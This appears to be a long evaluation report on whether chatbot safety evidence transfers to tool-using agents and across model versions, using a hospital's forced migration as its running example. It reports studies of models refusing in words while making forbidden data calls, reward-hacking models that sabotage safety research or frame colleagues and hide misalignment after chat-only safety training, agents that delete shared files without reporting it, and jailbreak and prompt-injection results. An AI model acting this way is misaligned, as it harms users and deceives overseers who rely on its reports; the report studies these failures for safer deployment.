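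Yu and colleagues' figures for attempted and completed violations are harder to interpret. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of runs when the simulator blocked them, and completed one in 41% when the simulator let them through. The 41% comes from the condition without a guardrail, so blocking cannot explain the difference, although Yu and colleagues conclude that guardrails stopped nearly half of the violations. The two rates may differ because they were calculated from different totals. The rate for both tool conditions together is also 82%, or 82 of 100 runs, which would mean 41 violations in each condition. Dividing 41 by one condition's 50 runs gives 82%, while dividing it by all 100 runs gives 41%.

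Even so, a deployer should record attempts separately. If the hospital's software rejects every forbidden change to a medication list, the patients' records will look fine however often the model tries to make one. The hospital would learn of the problem only by counting the rejected changes, or when someone loosened the software's rules.

### Requests that a model refuses in chat

Evidence from two older open models and one banking task is limited. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had one version for ordinary chat and another for a model with tools. A tool call counted as unsafe if it matched one of 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or making a trade without the required approval.

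The last two columns of the table show how often a model made an unsafe call on requests it had refused in chat and on requests it had not refused. The final column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call with tools (%) | Unsafe call if refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call if not refused in chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 |
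| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 |

All five models made unsafe tool calls less often on requests they had refused in chat, so a refusal was some evidence of safer tool use. Llama's rate of unsafe calls halved, but Qwen's fell only from 62% to 52%. Chat refusal rates were a poor way to choose between models, because Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but Qwen made nearly twice as many unsafe calls.

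The tool versions also named particular tools, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. Explicit safety instructions in the system prompt cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls on refused requests from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

To find a cause, Gupta and colleagues looked inside the models and identified a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests and is associated with refusing. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker in the tool version than in the chat version. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. The weakened pattern therefore explains part of the problem, and more of it in some models than in others.

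### Refusing in words while acting

Newer commercial models can refuse and carry out the same request in a single run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models with tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance, by requesting data that the models should not access. Most requests used jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%.

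Much of Claude's lead came from the 74% of runs in which it made no tool calls. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira see this as a sign that Claude was avoiding tools rather than judging better. That may be unfair to Claude, since making no call is often the right response to an improper request, and excluding runs without calls removes many of its successes.

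The final message was sometimes misleading. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of the GPT-5.2 runs that ended in a refusal also contained a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so some of these models may have looked at the data before declining. Even so, the data would have left the database, and hospital staff who checked only the final messages would see a refusal and miss the query.

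*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also found that models declined in words after they had already sent the retrieval call. Training on 80 written refusals, mixed with harmless examples, stopped these calls in some models, but Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making legitimate calls as well. A provider that responds to a complaint about its chatbot by training it to refuse in text may therefore leave the behavior of its API customers' agents unchanged, or stop those agents from making legitimate calls.

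### Safe because it cannot act

An agent may also avoid harm because it can't do the task. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a smartphone. The paper collected 700 moments from real use of more than 130 Android apps, each chosen because the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap subscribe. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does no harm but shows no judgement either.

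The team counted these irrelevant actions separately. The table covers the 684 moments they could score automatically. Its last column shows safe actions as a share of all safe and unsafe actions.

| Agent | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Neither (%) | Safe when it acted relevantly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2 | 14.2 | 26.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
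| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4 | 28.5 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5 | 41.5 | 48.0 | 20.2 |

AutoGLM caused no harm in 90.5% of cases, slightly more than Gemini, but it chose the safe action in only 19%. A new version could easily cause harm more often without having worse judgement. If it could handle every screen but still took one unsafe action for every two safe ones, its unsafe rate would rise from 9.5% to about 33%. An organisation that relied on the old version's harmless record would see a sudden regression after an update that the provider had correctly described as an improvement.

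Agents also appeared safer when they were made less able. When the researchers removed the screenshots from a subset of 200 cases, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but irrelevant actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with taking a relevant action and at only 0.24 with choosing the safe one, though eight agents are too few to estimate the second correlation well. The test also scores only one next action, so it cannot show whether an agent would have recovered from a mistake.

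Text tests have the same weakness. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a base model scored well on two safety benchmarks because it rarely gave a coherent answer.

### Safety scores across many models

If a model's conduct in chat generally predicted its conduct with tools, models that did well on chat-safety tests should also do well on agent-safety tests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on the two kinds of test for models released in 2024 and 2025. The agent test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. The chat test used harmful prompts from StrongREJECT with three jailbreak wordings.

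Across 19 models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The 95% interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), but this is the best evidence that some safety findings carry over from chat to agents. Both tests measure willingness to help with something harmful. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it is unable to do the task. This may partly explain why the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score among the 18 models that completed the three main agent-safety tests.

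Correlations with other kinds of misconduct were much weaker. AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. Chat jailbreak scores correlated at 0.21 with resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data returned by a tool. With so few models, the true values could be zero or much higher. Chat-safety scores seem much more useful for predicting whether an agent will agree to openly harmful tasks than whether a malicious document could take control of it.

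Agent-safety tests don't agree well with one another either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four of them and found a concordance of 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) recombined the prompts and scoring methods of five chat benchmarks, changing the scoring method affected scores more than changing the prompts did. The chat benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content but not on privacy, the category that probably matters most to a hospital. A correlation between one chat score and one agent score is therefore weak evidence about other pairs of tests.

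### Well behaved in chat, misaligned in agentic tasks

Safety training can create a gap between how a model behaves in conversation and how it behaves when using tools. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking in the kind of coding environments Anthropic uses to train its products. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The models then misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research.

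*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises what happened when the Anthropic team added safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests. This doesn't mean that the models misbehaved 70% of the time. Anyone who had tested them only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

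The most effective remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it does not associate hacking with being a bad actor. The model still learns to hack, but MacDiarmid and colleagues reported 75% to 90% less misalignment. Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. Adding the permission afterwards, by rewriting finished training examples and fine-tuning on them, did not prevent misalignment, especially in agentic tests.

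In their own experiments, Dubiński and colleagues showed that the hidden misbehaviour can appear without tools. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to put its answers in a Python template. Integrated deployments often ask for structured output like this, and chatbot users rarely do. But the template had this effect because it resembled the insecure code in the training data, so most output formats would presumably be harmless in most models. Further training on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour also helped much more than in the Anthropic study. After this training, a model first fine-tuned only on insecure code gave misaligned answers with the template 0.41% of the time.

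Other teams have reproduced parts of Anthropic's result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports one such reproduction, run at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models learned to reward hack fairly reliably but became misaligned only sometimes. In the listed runs, the misalignment rate ranged from 0% to 4.4% on one set of open-ended questions, and from 0% to 71% in an agentic scenario where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague. A scenario built around a temptation is a harsher test than a list of questions, so tools may not be the only reason for the difference.

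Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. Inoculation prompting reduced misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to hack, whereas Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from it. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model appeared to accept this idea when questioned, and it maintained that position in debate. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than models without the earlier training, so its answers in conversation had been a poor guide to the effect of later training.

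Both teams tested their models right after the reinforcement learning, without any chat-style safety training in between. Their results support the claim that reward hacking can cause wider misalignment, but the teams did not test whether chat-style safety training then hides it.

### Sorting defects by what they need

How much a chat report tells a deployer depends on what triggers the defect. Some defects appear in both chat and tool use. If GPT-4o accepts a confidently stated wrong dose, it can give a ChatGPT user a wrong answer and put a wrong entry in the hospital's medication list. Compliance with openly harmful requests probably also appears in both, given the correlation of 0.72. A chat report is a useful warning of these defects, although their rate may differ in tool use.

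Other defects are tendencies the model already has but doesn't show in ordinary conversation, as with Anthropic's reward-hacking models and the requests that Qwen refused in chat but carried out with tools. In these cases a clean chat record is falsely reassuring, and more chat testing of the same kind won't help. The hospital would have to test with its own tools, system prompt and output format.

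A third group of defects can occur only when a model has tools, so a chat product without tools provides no evidence about them. Examples are obeying an instruction hidden in a tool's output, granting an app an unnecessary permission and inventing a result after a failed database call.

The line between conversational and tool-use defects depends partly on how one describes the defect. A model needs a transfer tool to split a payment, but it can recommend splitting one without the tool, and Mistral sometimes gave this sort of rule-breaking advice in text. When a complaint is about bad advice, the hospital should work out what the corresponding action would be in its own system and test for that.

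### When the consumer product is also an agent

Consumer chat products now include agents that browse websites, run code and use other services, so the public can discover many of these defects too. This makes consumer experience more relevant to integrated deployments. The phone-use tests involve everyday tasks such as downloading a song, and an agent that pays for a subscription without asking will soon attract complaints. For a hospital whose model uses tools, reports about a consumer agent are better evidence than reports about a chatbot. But the hospital's agent and the consumer agent still differ in ways that affect how often a defect occurs and how much harm it does.

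A consumer agent may need its user's permission before it pays or sends anything, while an integrated one may have standing permission to act. Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls. The models attempted these calls about equally often either way, although the test could have missed a difference smaller than about 10 percentage points. With a neutral system prompt, blocking the calls and redacting personal data cut leaks by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

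The data differ as well. A consumer agent mostly handles its own user's information, but the hospital's agent could reach every patient's records. The subject of the data may also change how the model behaves. Agents in the same study avoided forbidden calls in 56% of runs on employment data but only 20% of runs on education data, averaged over the six models.

A longer run can make failures more or less likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were less safe at the start of a session than after some routine tasks. Adding ordinary task requests to the history improved safety by 17% on average, even with the agent's responses left blank. A hospital agent that starts afresh for each patient could therefore behave worse than a consumer agent midway through a long session. But a longer run also gives a rare fault more chances to occur.

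Finally, an integrated agent's actions feed other systems. A wrong change to a medication list could reach the pharmacy's software before a nurse reads the summary. Connected systems also make faults harder to catch by checking one action at a time. Cartagena and Teixeira cite work by Li and colleagues in which attackers combined individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences, with a success rate above 90%. A hospital that approves each tool call separately could miss such a sequence, so its tests should follow whole tasks through every system the agent can change.

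## Comparisons of successive model versions

Even if a hospital finds a consumer agent with tools like its own, it learns only about the version that agent was running. Providers replace versions every few months, so the hospital needs to know how much of what it has learned will still be true after an update. The most direct way to find out is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare their answers one by one.

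### What an average hides

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured such flips in image recognition, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) did the same for language tasks. The second paper found that they were common even after only slight changes to the training process.

Suppose the hospital tests two versions on 1,000 notes. The old version gets 800 right and the new one gets 850 right, and the results overlap like this:

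| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new one gets wrong, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all cases instead, which would give 4%, so rates from different papers are not always comparable. The new version also fixes 90 cases, so its average is five points better even though the hospital has 40 errors it didn't have before.

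The two averages alone would not have shown this. The new version could also have gone from 800 to 850 by breaking nothing and fixing 50 cases, or by breaking 150 and fixing all 200 of the old errors.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds a second measure, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In the example, it is 40 out of 150, or 27%. The hospital may already know about the other 110 errors, which the old version also made. A list of the old version's defects would therefore still be useful after this update, but 90 of its 200 entries would be out of date and it would miss the 40 new errors. Those may be the most dangerous, because the nurses who check the summaries have learned where the old version goes wrong and may not look closely elsewhere.

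### Flip rates in real updates

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong. The second column is the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

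| Update | Gain | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 4 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 9 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 20 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

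The researchers treated a sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because Llama 3 was so much stronger that few of Llama 2's correct answers were available to study.

All five updates raised average accuracy, but on every benchmark each new version got some questions wrong that its predecessor had got right. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but got wrong a quarter of the questions that the older model had answered correctly. The worst case was Mistral on MATH, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved, although its overall score rose by 1.8 points.

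Some of the multiple-choice flips probably occurred because the old version guessed correctly and the new one didn't. The models had to answer these questions without working through them, and on GPQA they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The GSM8K results for Qwen are a better guide to an update between competent models. The old version solved roughly nine in ten problems, and the new one failed 2.6% of the problems the old one had solved.

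*MUSCLE* (2024) found flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Sheng and Lu's results fit that pattern loosely at best, since the smallest gain on GSM8K came with the fewest flips. But both papers show that an update can change many individual answers even when the published score rises only a little. This complicates Trager's condition for iterative deployment, which is that changes between frequent releases are small.

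### Trying to predict the flips

A deployer could tolerate some negative flips if it knew which requests were at risk, because it could send those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested seven signals that might identify these requests. Three describe a single model: its confidence in its answer, the gap between its two top-ranked options, and how widely its attention is spread over the input. The other four measure how much the update changed the probabilities of the answer options, the likelihood of a given answer, the probabilities of each next token, and the model's internal representation of the text.

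They tested whether each signal improved on the new model's confidence alone. They trained a simple classifier on part of the data, then used it to rank the remaining cases by risk. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that stayed correct, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely added anything. Signals that compare versions helped more on harder tasks. On MATH, the change in likelihood improved the ranking for three of the five updates. On HumanEval, it raised the score by 0.215 for Gemma but lowered it by 0.112 for Mistral. These HumanEval figures are rough because each update had only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several signals seldom beat the best single one.

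Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains the difference. In their account, a multiple-choice answer is a single decision, so the model's confidence captures most of the risk, whereas a program can be fluent and generated with high confidence throughout but still fail because of one line. Question difficulty for the old model also only partly explains the flips. The old model's low confidence predicted them fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but was almost useless for some of the mathematics and programming updates.

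These scores overstate how well the method would work in use, because they cover only cases the old model got right, and a deployer doesn't know which those are. When Sheng and Lu included every case, confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, and sending those back to the old model doesn't help.

They nevertheless tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The worked example shows why this is difficult. If the hospital sent a random 100 of its 1,000 notes to the old model, it would repair about 4 of the 40 broken cases and lose about 9 of the 90 fixed ones. The hospital gains only if the signal picks out broken cases much better than fixed ones.

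Of the three updates Sheng and Lu tried, only Gemma on HumanEval gave a clear benefit. The best signal there caught 5 of 17 flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three programming problems. For Llama on MBPP, the repairs and losses cancelled out. For Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the signal that compared versions caught 27% of the flips, fewer than the 40% caught by confidence alone, and left accuracy slightly lower. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a deployer choosing in advance should expect to do worse.

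The plan has two further problems for a customer of a commercial API. Most of the signals require access to the model's internal activity or full probabilities, which closed models do not expose. The old model also has to be running, so the hospital will have no old model to fall back on once OpenAI shuts down its GPT-4o snapshot in January 2027. *MUSCLE* instead trains a small set of added weights so that the new model keeps more of the old one's correct answers. This doesn't require running the old model for each request, but it does require the right to train the new one.

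### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Benchmarks have one correct answer per question, but an integrated deployment usually has many requirements for each output, and its prompt mentions only some of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the unstated ones in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). Each test prompt stated 10 of the 20. Scripts or another model then checked every output against all 20, and these checks agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

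The models often met requirements that nobody had stated, doing so at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and worst on conditional ones, such as including a weather warning that only some trips need.

The team compared three snapshots of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Compliance stayed stable or improved for most combinations of update, prompt and requirement, but got worse for 22.9%. When the prompt did not state a requirement, compliance fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August snapshots of GPT-4o, which many people would regard as the same model, the output became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

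The way people write prompts helps to explain this. A developer usually starts with a short prompt, looks at some outputs, and adds an instruction for each problem, but doesn't add instructions for what the model already does well. The finished prompt is therefore tuned to one version's defaults, which nobody has listed. The hospital's GPT-4o might always put allergies near the top of a summary, although the prompt doesn't ask for it. Staff would come to rely on that, and would learn that it was specific to the August 2024 snapshot only when a later version put allergies elsewhere.

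If the hospital's summaries depended on 40 such habits and the 5.9% rate applied, an update would badly damage two or three of them. The rate comes from synthetic prompts for other tasks, so it is only a rough guide. The hospital will also skip several versions, and GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, may share few of GPT-4o's habits.

Complaints from chatbot users are unlikely to give warning of these regressions. Yang and colleagues point out that people writing a one-off prompt need only one satisfactory answer. Someone who notices that a ChatGPT summary omits the allergies asks for them and carries on, whereas the hospital's software sends the same prompt thousands of times without any follow-up.

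Stating every requirement is an imperfect remedy because models follow each instruction less reliably when a prompt contains many. The models followed single instructions 98.7% of the time. With 19 instructions in one prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for the August snapshot of GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. The team got better results from an automated search for the instructions worth including, which raised average compliance by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter. But the best selection depends on the model, so the deployer has to repeat the search after each update.

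### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

Comparisons of model versions are easy to misread. The best-known study of version drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the API. In its most quoted test, the models had to say whether a number was prime. GPT-4 seemed to have lost this ability within three months, and many readers took this as proof that it was getting worse.

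Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disputed that reading in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score and one that always answered "composite" would get zero, though neither could tell primes from composites. They argued that the models were guessing in both months and that only the favoured guess had changed. In their view, the study had found a change in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

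The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version labelled 99.7% of the numbers composite. The critics were therefore right about the June version, which performed close to chance, but the March version performed above chance. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the drop to a change in how GPT-4 handled the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote out its working, in replies averaging 638 characters, and scored only 59.6% without the instruction. The June version did not follow the instruction and gave a bare answer of about four characters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later said that slightly different prompts were needed to draw out the same capability.

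A new model version may fail on an old prompt even though it can still do the task. A person in a chat window may be able to solve the problem by rewording the question. But if an organisation's software sends a fixed prompt, its results will be wrong until somebody notices and rewrites the prompt.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months, while GPT-4's fell. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to give its answer before its reasoning, but by June it had mostly stopped doing so. The effect of updating one model therefore did not predict the effect of updating another from the same company. GPT-4 also got better at questions that require combining several facts, even as it got worse at the prime-number questions.

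### Telling an update from noise

A model can answer the same question differently without any update. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that the same version's answers differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Those rates are far below the 67.6% of GPT-4's answers that changed on another of their mathematics tasks, but they are close to the 5% flip rate in the hospital example. If the hospital reran the old version and 24 of its 800 previously correct cases came out wrong, it should expect about 24 of the 40 flips even if the update changed nothing.

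The same paper criticizes the drift studies it reviews because none states the smallest change it could have detected. Sheng and Lu generated one answer per question from each model, which is a related weakness. They cite work by Cacioli that recommends asking each question repeatedly.

Even a pinned version may not give stable results. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the hospital's snapshot, to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, a measure of the link between the evaluator and the agents' preferences averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. This claim is too strong, because a change in the serving stack or a fault in the test software could also turn every result to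 zero, and OpenAI's Ted Sanders has denied that the company changes API models silently. A hospital would want to know about a change this large whatever its cause, so it makes sense to rerun a small fixed test every week or so, even on a pinned version.

Clinical evidence of version drift seems scarce. Chen and colleagues included questions from the US medical licensing examination, but choosing an exam answer is different from summarising a patient's stay. Pu and colleagues' audit of patients' questions is closer to clinical work. From GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, invitations to continue the conversation became rarer in ChatGPT but more common through the API. A clinic using the API would therefore have expected the opposite change if it had relied on reports from ChatGPT users.

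### Cheating rates within one company's range

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that makes it easier to compare a developer's models with one another. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

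| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Google's models cheated at rates from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing that a product runs on "Gemini" is little help in predicting how often it will cheat. Even within Gemini 4, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon. The gap between the lowest and highest rates doesn't measure the effect of an update, because those two models differ in size as well as version (Flash models are Google's smaller, faster line).

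The two Claude Opus models are a fairer comparison of successive versions, and the cheating rate fell by about 10 points between them. Gray Swan's 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which excludes the older model's 14.1%, although that figure is uncertain too. Because the rate is an average over 25 scenarios, always cheating in one of them adds four points. A model with a low average could therefore still cheat regularly on one kind of task, so an organisation should look for the scenarios closest to its own work.

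A good result on one defect is also weak evidence about others. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to instructions hidden in documents and web pages, according to Faisal. Measured cheating also depends on the detector. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a new version cheats less obviously, part of its apparent improvement may be an artefact of the test.

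### What a forced migration requires

The hospital has until 14 January 2027 to replace its snapshot. Its first job is to record the old version's behaviour while that version still runs, by putting a few hundred varied notes through the complete system more than once each and keeping the outputs. After the shutdown, those records will be the only way to tell a negative flip from an error the old version also made.

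The hospital should then run the same notes through the new version, using its own prompt and scaffold, and count the cases the new version breaks separately from those it fixes. Someone has to read the broken cases, since one missing allergy matters more than 40 awkward phrasings. The hospital should do this even if the provider publishes forecasts of the new version's behavior in chat, because those forecasts describe its behavior on other people's prompts.

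Random notes are a poor test of requirements that apply only occasionally. If one patient in 50 takes a drug that requires a special warning, 100 random notes will include about two such patients. Yang and colleagues found models especially bad at guessing conditional requirements, so the hospital should write test notes for each such requirement. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking every requirement, stated or not, and reconsidering which ones to include in the prompt whenever the model changes. The nurses are the best source for the unstated requirements because they know what they expect to find in a summary.

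The hospital should also retest for known defects. It can keep its test for wrong doses, but last year's result applies only to last year's version. It should include defects it had solved with an instruction in the prompt, because the new version may ignore that instruction, as GPT-4 did in June 2023, or may no longer need it. If the system can use tools, the tests should also count attempts at forbidden actions, including those that the software blocks. Since the hospital has skipped every version in between, ChatGPT users' complaints about the replacement and closely related models are worth reading for ideas about what else to test.

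Medical device regulation has a formal way to tie such evidence to a version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results it will accept, and how the changes affect benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that fit it without a new submission. Changes outside the plan may need fresh review. Software that only drafts summaries for a nurse to check may well fall outside these rules, but a hospital can likewise set its pass marks before it sees a new version's results.

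The approach works best for a company that controls its own model. It can describe the next update in advance, and if the update fails the tests, it can keep selling the old version. A company that rents a model through an API can't count on either. OpenAI changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 at least twice during the notice period, so a plan written at the start could have named the wrong model. If the replacement fails a week before the shutdown, the customer has to find another model that passes or switch the feature off. It needs to finish testing early enough to try a second candidate, and it needs a way to do the work without the model in the meantime.

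## Forecasts from replaying chat traffic through a new model

A deployer can usually test a new version only after its release, but the provider has the model earlier and also has a record of what its chat users ask. OpenAI replays past chats through a new ChatGPT model to forecast how often it will misbehave, a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what the models did in use. Because the replayed chats were with the previous version, this is the most direct test of whether consumer experience with one version predicts the next.

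### How OpenAI makes a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old model's reply.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
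4. Have another model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. Freeze the forecast and the grading instructions. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

In the rate formula, the simulation keeps the old mix of inputs and measures the new model's chance of failure on it. It replaces only one reply and does not simulate the user's response to it, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

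Real conversations also make the test harder for a model to recognise, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional safety and ability tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. GPT-5 served only as a starting point, so the forecasts cover the three later releases. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

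Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered the main forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### Predicting which defects become more common

OpenAI's usual tests for disallowed content use "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers checked whether these prompts or the simulation better predicted if a category would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

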